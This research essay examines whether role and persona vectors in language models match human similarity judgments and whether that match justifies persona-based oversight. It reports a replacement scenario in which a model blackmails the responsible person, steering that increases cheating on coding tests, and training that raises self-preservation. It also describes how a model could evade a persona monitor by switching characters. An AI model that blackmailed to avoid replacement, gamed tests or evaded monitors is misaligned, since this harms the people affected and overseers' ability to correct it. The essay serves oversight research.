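Comparing a base model with its assistant-trained version would show whether that training changes the arrangement of roles, for example by making unpopular roles seem more pleasant. The base model should write some answers itself, which it did not do in Lu and colleagues' comparison.

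The results should include the overall correlation and the correlation within each field, each with its own noise ceiling. They should also include a correlation for each role, calculated from its similarities to the other 59, because the overall correlation could be high even if the model misplaced five of the ten criminals. Only 285 of the 1,770 pairs would involve those five. The correlations for single roles will be rough, so researchers would need to check whether the same roles are misplaced in both of the model's tables and for all three groups of raters.

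## Does agreement show what drives the model's behaviour?

Even a perfect score in such a study would describe only the model's activations. It wouldn't show that the arrangement of roles in those activations affects what the model does, and in principle the arrangement could have no effect at all.

### Same behaviour, different distances

In a made-up example, a network holds two numbers for each role, one for how caring it is and one for how much it involves working outdoors. The nurse is (1, 0), the lifeguard (1, 1) and the pirate (0, 1). The lifeguard is equally far from the nurse and the pirate. The network adds the two numbers, so its outputs are 1, 2 and 1. If we multiply the outdoor number by 10 and give it a tenth of the weight in the sum, the outputs are still 1, 2 and 1, but the lifeguard is now ten times as far from the nurse as from the pirate.

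Distances can also stay the same while the behaviour changes. If the original network leaves the outdoor number out of its sum, its outputs become 1, 1 and 0, although the three roles' positions haven't changed.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked this out for every network of a simple kind, with two tables of weights, W₁ and W₂, and nothing nonlinear in between. An input x produces the internal activations W₁x and then the output W₂W₁x. For any matrix Q that has an inverse,

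(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

so a network with the weights QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹ gives exactly the same outputs. Its activations are QW₁x, and unless Q only rotates or reflects them, their distances will generally differ. To show how much freedom this leaves, Braun and colleagues chose weights that made the activations for a set of items trace the shape of an elephant. The network still placed every item correctly in a hierarchy.

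Braun and colleagues proved that, among these equivalent networks, all those with the smallest possible weights share a single similarity table, which the training data determine. Networks that have to keep working when noise disturbs their weights must also use representations that reflect the task. Requiring a network to handle noisy inputs or perform well on new examples does not impose this constraint. Developers commonly penalize large weights during training, so real models may have less freedom than the elephant example suggests, but nobody has shown how far this applies to roles in a language model.

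### Different features, same distances

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, built networks that scored high on RSA for the wrong reason. They trained one image classifier on ordinary pictures in ten categories. To train a second classifier, they added to every picture a single pixel whose position revealed the category. They arranged the ten positions so that the distances between them resembled the distances between categories in the first classifier.

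The second network learned to rely only on the pixel. It classified pictures almost perfectly when the pixel was there and did little better than chance when it wasn't. On pictures with the pixel, though, its similarity table matched the ordinary network's about as well as a second ordinary network's would. When Dujmović and colleagues put the pixels in unrelated positions, a network trained on those pictures also relied on the pixel, but its similarity table matched the ordinary network's much less closely.

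They repeated this with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. Networks that relied on a small patch in each picture matched these recordings as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did. In a further experiment, they put the pixels for animate things near one another and those for inanimate things elsewhere, without copying the brain's distances. This was enough to match human brain scans as well as an ordinary network did.

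For roles, the topic of conversation could be a confound like the pixel, since topic alone could group nurses with doctors and judges with lawyers. A lexical baseline can catch part of this, but Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that fully removes unidentified confounds. They also don't claim to have found such a confound in any published result.

Testing a second list of items can help reveal differences that the first list missed. In a simpler simulation, two systems that worked quite differently agreed closely on birds and bicycles but not on dogs and airplanes.

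### Large features and small ones

A feature's share of the geometry is also a poor measure of its importance to the output. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a network trained to answer two independent yes-or-no questions about each input. The easy question depended on a simple weighted sum of the input's values, and the hard one on a complicated combination of them. The network learned to answer both perfectly on new examples, but just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one for about 5%.

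RSA makes this imbalance worse. Suppose the activations held only these two features, unrelated to each other, each dividing the items in half, with ten times as much variance for the easy one. Two items that differ on the easy feature would be ten units apart in squared distance, and two that differ on the hard feature one unit apart. The table of squared distances would correlate with a table based on each feature alone at

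easy: 10/√(10² + 1²) ≈ 0.995

hard: 1/√(10² + 1²) ≈ 0.10

Half of what the network does would barely show up in a similarity comparison. In Lampinen and colleagues' comparisons, a network that answered both questions looked very much like one trained only on the easy question. Networks trained only on the hard question didn't look very similar even to one another.

Part of the reason is that networks learn simple features first, and features learned early take up more of the activations. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Complicated features can also have several internal forms that no linear transformation converts into one another, so two networks may compute the same thing in incompatible ways. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which first reported the experiments, found similar biases in transformers,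 the type of network behind language models. Features that were more common in the training data also accounted for more variance. Using cosine similarity didn't solve the problem.

A plausible example for roles is an adviser who lies only when nobody can check. Because that disposition depends on a combination of conditions, it might account for very little of the variance but still determine what the model does in the cases that matter. The adviser's vector could then be close to an honest adviser's, and a human rater who saw only their ordinary conversations would also judge the two similar.

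### What defenders of RSA reply

The geometry that RSA measures is still worth studying because, as Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017) point out, it determines how well any feature can be decoded from the activity. The similarity table therefore describes what information is easily available to the rest of the system, whichever neurons carry it.

Some philosophers go further and hold that a state gets its meaning from its relations to other states. On that view, two systems with matching tables have matching representations by definition. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the match can disappear when the items change, and that psychologists usually want to know which features a system responds to.

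Lampinen and colleagues still defend a moderate use of RSA. In their network, the easy feature that dominated the activations did drive half of the outputs. The network trained on both questions looked like the one trained on the easy question because the two shared a computation. Activations can be much harder to interpret, since some forms of encryption allow calculations on data that stay encrypted throughout. But such calculations are generally too slow to be practical, which may be one reason real networks use more readable formats.

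It is less clear how often the problem arises in practice. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compares RSA with a measure restricted to the dimensions that matter for a decision. The two measures tended to rise and fall together on data from monkeys, but in a simulation, correlations irrelevant to the task far outweighed the relevant ones in the RSA score.

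The argument about decoding concerns what later layers could use. Whether they do use it takes an experiment on the model in question.

### A map of demographic groups

Robbani has run the most direct experiment so far, though on demographic groups rather than roles. It compares the arrangement of the groups inside a model with the survey answers of people in those groups, then tests whether the arrangement affects the model's own answers.

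The human data come from 15 rounds of the American Trends Panel, a Pew Research Center survey. Robbani defined 169 groups, called cells, by pairs of attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. For every pair of cells with the same two attributes, the distance is the average difference between their answers to up to 300 shared questions. The difference on one question is how far along the answer scale one cell's responses would have to move, on average, to match the other's. These distances measure differences in opinion rather than stereotypes about the groups, because nobody judged how similar the groups seem.

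Robbani gave Mistral-7B, an open model trained only to predict text, four differently worded descriptions of each group. He recorded activations at the last token in 1,089 places: the outputs of all 1,024 attention heads, 33 points along the residual stream, and the 32 other processing blocks. Each place has its own dissimilarity matrix.

With over a thousand candidate heads, the best head's correlation could reach about 0.34 to 0.46 at the upper end of its chance range. Robbani therefore chose the best head using some of the wordings or groups and measured agreement on the rest. The next two columns of the table are for one head in layer 11, which Robbani used for all six attribute pairs after noticing it among the top scorers. They show its agreement as a share of the attenuation ceiling, and the agreement that remains after controlling for similarities between the words in the descriptions.

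| Attributes | Held-out agreement | Share of ceiling | After lexical control | Effect of swapping identity (% of error) | p-value for layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59–0.63 | 74% | 0.59 | 2.6 | 0.022 |
| Education and income | 0.58–0.63 | 70% | 0.35 | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| Religion and party | 0.50–0.52 | 68% | 0.59 | 1.6 | 0.15 |
| Race and party | 0.41–0.52 | 69% | 0.58 | 3.6 | 0.11 |
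| Race and ideology | 0.30–0.41 | 53% | 0.37 | 9.2 | 0.002 |
| Race and religion | 0.21–0.32 | 39% | 0.23 | 1.2 | 0.27 |

The agreement is real for most of the attributes, since it remained significant after the lexical control in five of the six pairs. The exception was race and religion (p = 0.056). For education and income, agreement fell from 0.67 to 0.35, probably because words for levels of schooling and income already have an obvious order. Noise doesn't explain the remaining disagreement. Agreement reached only 39% to 74% of the ceiling, which means the model's similarities and human judgments share about 15% to 55% of the reliable variation.

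Robbani then repeated the measurements on Qwen3-8B and two versions of it that were trained further to simulate people. Held-out agreement ranged from 0.22 to 0.61. In all three models, race and religion was again the only pair that failed the significance test. The extra training barely changed the arrangement.

### Does the model use the map?

Robbani next had Mistral answer survey questions as a member of each group, and read its predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt brought the predictions only about 0.004 closer to the new group's real answers, which is under 2% of the total error of about 0.37. On one question, the real answers of people aged 18 to 29 and those aged 50 to 64 differ by 11 percentage points, but the model's answers for the two groups differed by only 1.7 points.

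On the table's broader set of questions, the average was 3.2%. An instruction-trained version of Mistral reached 3.9%, so the weak response isn't limited to models without chat training. However, these results cover only answer letters, which can differ from what a model writes in free text.

Swapping the prompt shows how much identity matters in total. Robbani used activation patching to find out where it matters. The model processes a question as a member of one group, but the experimenter replaces one layer's activations at the identity token with those recorded for another group. If the model uses the information in those activations, its answer should move towards the second group's real answers.

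Robbani patched all 32 heads of a layer at once, for 12 pairs of groups per attribute pair and 20 questions per pair of groups. The significance test treats each pair of groups as one observation, flips the signs of the 12 average effects in all 4,096 possible ways, and counts how often the result is at least as strong as the observed one. At layer 11, only the race and ideology pair had a significant effect after correction for multiple tests, even though its agreement with the survey was among the lowest. The education and income pair had some of the highest agreement but no significant effect at any layer.

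Patching the single head with the faithful map never shifted answers significantly in the right direction. For race and religion, it moved answers away from the truth on average and did worse than patching a random head in all 12 pairs. Scrambling the vector's 128 numbers before patching disturbed the output twice as much but moved answers in no consistent direction. The harm therefore seems to come from the vector's content and not merely from the disruption.

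Robbani concludes that how faithfully a model arranges roles doesn't determine whether its behaviour depends on that arrangement. The contrast is less sharp in the effect sizes than in the p-values. At layer 11, the patch reproduced 42% of the effect of changing the whole prompt for race and ideology, and 41% for age and party, which had the highest agreement. The main difference is that the effect was more consistent across the 12 pairs for race and ideology. Education and income had the largest raw shift, but it varied too much between pairs to be significant. With only 12 pairs, a non-significant result is weak evidence that the model ignores the information.

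Six pairs of attributes are also too few to estimate how agreement relates to causal strength. A rank correlation across them would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant. The patching experiments covered only Mistral and changed one layer at a time, apart from one test of two layers together. If several layers carry copies of the same information, changing one may have little effect. The study does establish that high agreement came with no reliable effect in one case and that modest agreement came with a clear effect in another.

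The main agreement figures come from prompts that only describe the group. When Robbani measured the same head while the model was about to answer a survey question, agreement for education and income dropped from 0.67 to 0.10. It also fell in four other cases and rose only for race and religion, from 0.33 to 0.49. A map measured on descriptions may therefore be largely absent by the time the model acts.

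The map also gave little help with individual questions. A simple statistical model using the 128 numbers from the faithful head came 21% to 31% closer to the survey results than Mistral's own answers, but averaging the other groups' real answers to the same question was more accurate still. The statistical model could barely rank the groups on any single question, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.07, whereas a second survey of the same size would have reached over 0.8. Agreement across hundreds of questions doesn't mean the information is precise enough for one decision.

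### Emotions that change behaviour

A study of emotions is more encouraging. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which characters felt each of 171 emotions, from "happy" to "brooding". They then fed the stories back into the model and extracted a vector for each emotion (summarised in Anthropic, 2026).

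Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how activated or calm a person is). *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports that the main dimension of Claude's emotion vectors correlated with human valence at 0.81, and it found similar values in a small model from Google (0.83) and Apertus-8B (0.76). In the latter two models, the correlation with arousal was generally weaker and depended heavily on the stories used. It was more than twice as high in both models when the Google model wrote the stories as when Apertus did. All of these correlations compare a single dimension with human ratings, which is a less demanding test than comparing every pair of emotions.

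In one test, Sofroniew and colleagues also steered the model as it chose between pairs of activities. The 64 activities ranged from being trusted with something important to defrauding elderly people. Adding a pleasant emotion's vector while the model read an option made it more likely to prefer that option. The steering effects therefore followed valence, the same dimension that organizes the vectors. This comes much closer to showing that the vectors' arrangement matters than steering with a single vector could.

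In another test, the model acted as an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had material to blackmail the person responsible. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed that person in 22% of trials. Adding the "desperate" vector increased both blackmail and cheating on impossible programming tasks, while adding the "calm" vector reduced both. Adding "desperate" sometimes increased cheating without any sign of emotion in the text, so the vector does more than change the model's tone.

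Valence doesn't predict all of these effects. Weakening the "nervous" vector made blackmail more common, as did strengthening "desperate". Most people would judge both emotions to be unpleasant, tense and fairly similar, but here they seem to have opposite effects. Strengthening "angry" moderately also increased blackmail, but strengthening it a lot led the model to reveal the secret to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. An overseer who knew only that the model's emotion map resembled human judgments would have predicted some of these cases wrongly.

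The two studies also intervened differently, which could explain part of their disagreement. Robbani patched in activations of the size that another prompt produces, while steering adds a vector at whatever strength the researcher picks. Steering shows how the model would behave with more of what the vector represents, which may not be what normally drives its behaviour. When Robbani multiplied the patch by five, the answers moved in the wrong direction for all three attribute pairs tested.

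### Detecting is easier than steering

Frising and Balcells used regression to find vectors for the Big Five traits in Llama 3.3 70B. Their results show that a direction can carry information about a trait but have little effect on the model's behaviour. The vectors cleanly separated adjectives at the two ends of each trait, even though the researchers hadn't used those adjectives to build them, which is good evidence that the directions detect the traits.

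To test steering, they gave the model ten statements, five typical of extraverts and five of introverts, and asked it to pick the five that fitted it best. Adding the extraversion vector shifted its choices as expected, but half the statements came from the questionnaire used to build the vectors. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no effect at any strength they tried. They saw little change in open-ended answers either, although they read the outputs without scoring them.

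Their method may partly explain this failure. They added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, and they derived it by regression instead of a difference of averages. Bhandari and colleagues successfully steered Big Five traits using other directions, so these traits may still affect Llama's behaviour. The failure does show that accurate detection can't replace a test of control, and that a result from a bare questionnaire may not hold once the prompt assigns a role.

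### How much of the geometry appears in behaviour

If a model's internal similarities drive its choices, researchers should be able to recover those similarities from the choices alone. Schiekiera and colleagues tried this with their 5,000 nouns and eight language models. In one task, a model saw a noun with 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. In the other, a free-association task, it responded to a noun with five words. The researchers treated two nouns as similar if they led to similar responses, and compared these similarities with those in the models' activations.

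The correlation between a model's activations and its behaviour averaged 0.43 for the choice task and 0.18 for free association, so the apparent link depends heavily on how researchers question the model. Even for the choice task, activations and behaviour share only about 18% of their variation, and the lists of nearest neighbours overlap by 20% to 29%. Part of the gap must come from noise in the choices and from averaging over all layers, many of which may have little to do with the task.

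The other seven models' activations were a much better predictor than the choices (0.74). Most of what the choices revealed was common to all the models. Adding the choices to the other models' similarities and two lexical baselines explained only about two percentage points more of the variation on new words. Models can evidently share much internal structure that these choices don't reveal.

Schiekiera and colleagues note that their results are correlational. They suggest changing specific activations and checking whether the similarities in the model's choices shift as predicted.

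### The test an RSA result needs

For roles, the most suitable test combines that idea with Robbani's patching. Suppose a model refuses to reveal a client's secret 90% of the time when it plays a judge and 30% of the time when it plays a pirate. A researcher runs the judge prompt but pastes in the pirate's activations, at the layer where RSA found agreement with people. If refusals fall to 60%, the patch has reproduced half the effect of changing the prompt:

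(90 − 60) / (90 − 30) = 0.5

Pasting in recorded activations keeps the change to a natural size. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a very strong intervention can overwhelm other mechanisms and make one of several causes look like the only one. The control should be a scrambled version of the pirate's activations, so that the effect of a general disturbance doesn't count as a success. The researcher should also remeasure the similarities in this situation, since Robbani's map changed so much between a description and a question.

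Patching between one pair of roles would only show that the layer matters. To test whether the arrangement of roles matters, the researcher has to patch between many pairs and check whether the similarities predict the results. If it does matter, replacing the judge's activations with a lawyer's should change refusals less than replacing them with a pirate's. But a larger distance also means a larger change to the activations, which would probably have more effect even if the arrangement were irrelevant. Each patch therefore has to be compared with its scrambled version, and the similarities have to predict the direction of the change in behaviour as well as its size. The analysis should count roles or pairs of roles as observations, not questions, because asking a thousand questions about the same 12 pairs doesn't increase the number of pairs tested.

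The most informative pairs are those where the model and people disagree. If the model places judges near pirates and people don't, patching activations between the two roles tests whether that similarity carries over to the model's behaviour. If patching barely changes the model's refusals but switching the whole prompt changes them a lot, the difference between judge and pirate must reach the output from somewhere other than the layer that RSA measured.

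## Should agreement or mismatch change trust in persona-based oversight?

Overseers can use persona vectors to interpret a monitor's label, such as "deceptive", to predict which other traits will change when a developer trains or steers a model on one trait, and to keep a model close to its intended character. Having similarities between persona vectors that match human judgments helps much more with some of these uses than with others.

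### Reading a label off a monitor

An overseer can take a label such as "ruthless" at face value only if its vector has the neighbours a person would expect. Those neighbours must also stay the same wherever the monitor runs, but they can change with the persona.

In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican. They measured where 9,493 common words fell along two directions in its activations, one from conservative to liberal and one from bad to good. With no persona, the two positions were unrelated (a correlation of 0.02). Words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" under the liberal persona (0.75), as were words closer to "conservative" under the conservative persona (0.79).

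A model's persona can affect the output of classifiers used as monitors. Kozlowski and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier to recognize true statements and morally acceptable actions, on uncontroversial examples with no persona. The classifiers stayed accurate on ordinary examples under both the liberal and conservative personas, except that one truth classifier's accuracy fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative one. But for contested actions that conservatives tend to endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and 67% to 97% under the conservative one, although the classifiers hadn't changed.

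Beckmann and Butlin describe a similar result for a direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. In the default persona, the direction responds strongly to creative writing and weakly to writing a phishing email. When the model plays an evil character, the direction responds strongly to phishing. It consistently tracks what the current character likes.

Agreement with human judgments doesn't prevent this problem, because liberals and conservatives disagree about what is good. The differences between the two personas resembled those between word vectors trained on liberal and on conservative texts, with an average correlation of 0.64 across eight models. So a monitor can mislead an overseer because the model imitates a human point of view well. Overseers who rely on a label need to test it under the personas a model might adopt, as well as the default one.

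### Predicting what else will change

Most people would expect a model trained to be more cooperative to become more agreeable too, but no more willing to help with a crime. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tested whether such expectations hold. They trained three models on each of 24 traits separately and measured how the other traits shifted. For the human prediction, they used correlations between similar traits from personality research, as supplied by Claude Opus 5.5.

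| Basis for the prediction | Rank correlation with the observed shifts |
|---|---|
| The same training on other models | 0.71 |
| Asking for the trait in a system prompt | 0.58 |
| The average shift after training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | 0.35 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The models' forecasts about themselves | 0.24 |

The correlation between the human-based predictions and the models' shifts rose from 0.32 to 0.41 for the pairs of traits most closely related in people. Hunter and colleagues say the predictions capture about half of the predictable signal, since the three models' shifts correlated with one another at only 0.69. Measured by shared variance, the predictions capture closer to a fifth (0.32²/0.69² ≈ 0.22).

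Much of the change had little to do with the trait in question. Qwen3.5-9B tended to move back towards its base model whatever the training was about, becoming more willing to claim sentience and less caring towards the user. An overseer would not expect this from what they know about human personality.

Some of the errors also involved the behaviors that matter most for safety. Training for cooperation made all three models more compliant with harmful requests and less agreeable, the opposite of what human psychology predicts. Training a model to claim sentience made it much more inclined to self-preservation. Hunter and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and example answers for one trait always carry hints of others, so individual results could change. But an overseer who trusted intuition would have had no reason to check for harmful compliance after cooperation training.

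The model's own geometry can be a better guide, at least for steering. Kozlowski and colleagues steered along one direction, such as soft–hard, and measured how this changed the model's ratings of words on another, such as good–bad. The cosine between the two directions predicted the change, with correlations of 0.59 under the liberal persona and 0.74 under the conservative one. When they used the opposite persona's cosines instead, the correlations fell to 0.44 and 0.57. This is good evidence that the arrangement of directions affects behaviour, although the study measured only one-word answers.

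An overseer who has the vectors can measure these cosines directly, whether or not they resemble human judgments. Agreement with human judgments helps mainly before anyone has measured the cosines, when an overseer has to guess which of many possible traits to test.

### Holding a model near its default persona

Lu and colleagues provide the main evidence that models drift from their default persona and that developers can prevent it. They had other AI models play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, and repeated this with three different simulated users. The models stayed close to the default persona while helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the Assistant Axis.

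To test whether this position matters, Lu and colleagues had models answer a harmless question in each of 275 roles and then asked a harmful one. Roles farther from the assistant produced more harmful answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, so position explained about 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Distance from the assistant is therefore a warning sign, but it can't show which character the model has moved towards.

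Their remedy, activation capping, changes the activations only when they fall below a threshold on the axis. If h is the activation, v the Assistant Axis scaled to a length of 1, and τ the threshold, the new activation is

h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

With a threshold of 5, an activation at position 2 gives min(2 − 5, 0) = −3, so the formula adds 3v and moves the activation to 5. An activation at position 7 stays at 7. Lu and colleagues set the threshold near the default persona's average position and applied the cap at 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80.

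Lu and colleagues tested capping on jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. These ones did so by assigning the model a harmful persona. Without capping, they produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without the persona. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% and did not reduce overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. That would still leave about 26% to 35% of answers harmful. The researchers chose the best of many settings using jailbreaks from the same collection, so the benefit might be smaller on new ones.

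Capping also helped in longer conversations. Without it, Llama 3.3 70B endorsed a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind and missed a clear mental health emergency. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same messages with capping, the model identified serious distress and encouraged the user to connect with other people.

None of this required human similarity judgments. Capping requires the default persona's position and evidence that harm tends to follow when the model moves away from it. Human-like geometry might help an overseer guess the side effects, such as making an angel persona more like an assistant when the aim was to change only a demon persona, but testing the capped model is a more direct way to find them.

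Developers still have to check where a cap works. Lu and colleagues tested no frontier or reasoning models, and Yoo and colleagues found that the axis changes with the language. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports persona drift across 23 frontier models from ten organizations, with substantial drift in some of them during long coding sessions, so coding may keep a model stable only for a while. A single reminder prompt, which needs no access to activations, largely restored the assistant's usual manner, but it did no better than a placebo at restoring compliance with some formatting rules.

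### When training moves the assistant itself

Drift within a conversation is temporary, but training can change the default persona permanently. Training a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which is called emergent misalignment.

In an informal study posted on an online forum in 2026, researchers compared role vectors before and after such training in several families of open models. Most of the change was a single shift that moved all the roles in a similar direction. The assistant role often moved farther than the typical role, and within each family, the models in which it moved farthest relative to the other roles were the most misaligned. Steering against the shared shift reduced misalignment in Qwen models but not in Llama models.

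The evidence is still limited because each family had only three to five retrained models, and only Qwen had enough for a meaningful significance test. The shared shift also appeared in a model that stayed aligned after narrow training, so the shift alone is not a sign of misalignment.

RSA cannot detect the shared shift. If training adds the same vector s to two roles u and v, the difference between them stays the same:

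(u + s) − (v + s) = u − v

A model's table of distances could therefore match human judgments equally well before and after harmful training. The assistant's extra movement would affect only its distances to the 275 other roles, which make up 0.7% of the 37,950 pairs. An overseer would do better to directly track the assistant's position after each round of training.

### The case for trusting agreement

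The fullest argument that human intuition should carry over to language models comes from Anthropic's persona selection model, which treats the Assistant as one of the characters a model learned from text. It gives three reasons to expect that overseers can audit a model's internals. First, the causes of dangerous behaviour should be familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. Second, the model should represent the Assistant's deception much as it represents deceptive people in its training text, so researchers have plenty of examples for building a detector. Third, these traits may be active while the model writes, so a monitor could catch them.

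If this account is right, researchers should find that a model's internal similarities among roles resemble human judgments, and "deceptive" would have roughly the neighbours an overseer assumes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* supports the claim that models reuse what they learned from text, since vectors extracted early in pretraining still steered the finished assistant.

The account also explains emergent misalignment. People who secretly put security holes in code are usually malicious, so training on such code brings out a malicious character. Writing insecure code on request is not a sign of malice, so the misalignment shrinks when the training prompts ask for insecure code. Someone reasoning about people could have predicted both results.

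Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model is "directionally correct" but "far from exhaustive". The side effects of training partly resembled human trait correlations, but they also depended on the training method, which the persona selection model does not explain.

### Where the argument could fail

Anthropic does not claim that the Assistant's character explains everything a model does. On one extreme view, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. On the opposite view, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. On an intermediate view, a simple mechanism might switch between personas.

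A model could defeat a persona monitor by switching between characters, even if every label were accurate. Suppose a model can play one character who knows about events up to 2025 and another whose knowledge ends in 2020. If a developer trains the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, the model might learn to switch to the second character whenever the subject comes up. A monitor for deceptive personas would have nothing to detect, because neither character lies.

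Some desirable traits also have few human examples. Anthropic lists comfort with being turned off, coordination with many copies of oneself, and comfort with lacking lasting memory. Comfort with being turned off might suggest despair in a person but go with cooperation in an AI system, so human ratings are a poor guide to which associations between traits are safer.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model for the sake of argument but expects it to fail for artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Training text contains no real superintelligent beings, so a developer who creates one by rewarding success on programming and mathematics problems is extending the character beyond any example, by a process very different from how people mature. One commenter replied that motives reinforced throughout training would probably persist as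 the model became more capable. Anthropic expects the persona account to be more complete when a model learns less from scratch during later training. Agreement measured in today's model may therefore not apply to its successor, so an overseer needs to repeat the measurement.

A model can also have human-like structure and still behave in ways that don't fit it. Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, had 22 models rate themselves on 464 trait scales. The closed models' ratings closely followed the pattern of traits in fictional characters. But models that described themselves as precise still made up facts, and their flattery undermined their claims to be kind. The study measured self-descriptions rather than activations, so the result is only a warning by analogy.

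### How much should agreement count?

Agreement is weak evidence if nearly every model trained on human text shows it, and that may be the case. In Kozlowski and colleagues' study, eight models from four families changed in very similar ways between the liberal and conservative personas, with an average correlation of 0.84.

Suppose an overseer is 50% confident that persona-based oversight will work for a certain model. Suppose also that human-like geometry appears in 90% of the models for which it works and in 70% of those for which it doesn't. If the model's geometry turns out to be human-like, the overseer's confidence should become

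(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45/0.80 ≈ 56%

A mismatch would have a larger effect, because it is three times as common among the models for which oversight fails:

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.05/0.20 = 25%

That holds only if the measurements are reliable. If half of all comparisons are too noisy to detect agreement where it exists, agreement appears in 45% of the first group and 35% of the second, and finding it still raises confidence to 56%. But mismatch appears in the remaining 55% and 65%, so finding it lowers confidence only to 46%.

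By comparison, if 80% of the suitable models and 20% of the others passed a causal test, a pass would raise confidence that a model is suitable from 50% to 80%. All these percentages are invented, since nobody has measured how often oversight works in models with and without human-like geometry. Agreement would be more informative if it came from a comparison that unsuitable models often fail, perhaps one within groups of similar roles.

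### What a mismatch can mean

Suppose a model places "prison guard" close to "nurse", while people put the two far apart. The easiest explanation to check is noise. Researchers can rebuild both vectors from new prompts and questions to see whether the roles stay close. They should also count the usable answers. In gpt-oss-20b, Zeng and colleagues classed four of 19 general traits as intractable, meaning they were weak by default and the standard method could not reliably strengthen them. A trait may therefore appear in an odd position because it was measured badly.

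If the result is stable, the mismatch may come from the human ratings. Most raters have probably met more nurses than prison guards, and may know guards mainly from films. Researchers could ask people who have worked in prisons or hospitals to rate the roles. If they put the two roles close together, as the model does, the mismatch comes from a stereotype that the model lacks. The mismatch is then no reason to distrust the model, though an overseer who shares the stereotype could still misread the label.

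Both jobs involve watching over people in an institution, following rules and sometimes restraining someone. If well-informed raters also disagree with the model, the overseer has to decide whom to trust by looking at the model's behaviour. If the model makes similar choices in both roles, and swapping their activations changes little, human intuition is wrong about this pair and the overseer should rely on the model's own measure of which roles are similar. If its choices differ as people would expect, the vectors are missing something that affects behaviour, and the overseer shouldn't rely on them.

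If a persona has no human counterpart, raters should disagree with one another about where to put it, and the mismatch should mostly affect the Assistant or traits specific to AI. The mismatch might also appear only after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Better human ratings won't help in this case, so researchers have to define the trait by what the model does.

### One role among hundreds

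An overseer usually cares about a few dangerous roles, and an overall correlation is almost no help in judging agreement on any one of them. In a list of 275 roles, the saboteur role appears in only 274 of the 37,675 pairs. If agreement were 0.80 for all other pairs and zero for the saboteur's, the overall correlation would still be about 0.79. In Geng and colleagues' study, agreement varied this widely between traits.

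Studies meant to inform oversight should therefore report each dangerous role's own agreement score and nearest neighbours, and use extra prompts for roles that models often refuse to play.

### Why training for agreement would spoil the test

If a developer penalized a model during training whenever its role distances differed from human ones, the agreement score would rise but would no longer be useful evidence. In the example above, nearly 100% of both the suitable and the unsuitable models would then show agreement, so finding it would leave the overseer's confidence at 50%.

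Training could raise the agreement score without changing what the model does, as Braun and colleagues' equivalent networks suggest. Testing on roles kept out of training would show whether the new arrangement of roles extends to them, but not whether the model uses it. Choosing among many candidate models by their agreement scores would cause a milder version of the same problem.

Such training might still make models easier to oversee. To find out, developers would need behavioural tests that were not used in the training.

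### What to do with each result

The table applies to one role or trait at a time. "Agreement" means the role or trait's neighbours in the model match informed human judgments about as closely as the noise allows. A model passes the causal test if changing the vector shifts the model's behaviour in the direction the label implies, and by more than a scrambled vector does.

| | Causal test passed | Causal test failed |
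|---|---|---|
| **Agreement** | Use the label for monitoring and cautious correction. Let human intuition suggest which side effects to test, and repeat both tests after retraining and under other personas and languages. | Don't steer or cap with this vector. Use it as an alarm only if it predicts harmful behaviour in new conversations, and test other layers. |
| **Mismatch** | Rename the vector after the behaviour it produces. It can still support monitoring and correction, but predict side effects from the model's own geometry and from tests. | Measure again with new prompts and raters. If both results hold, drop the label and rely on other safeguards, such as monitoring outputs. |
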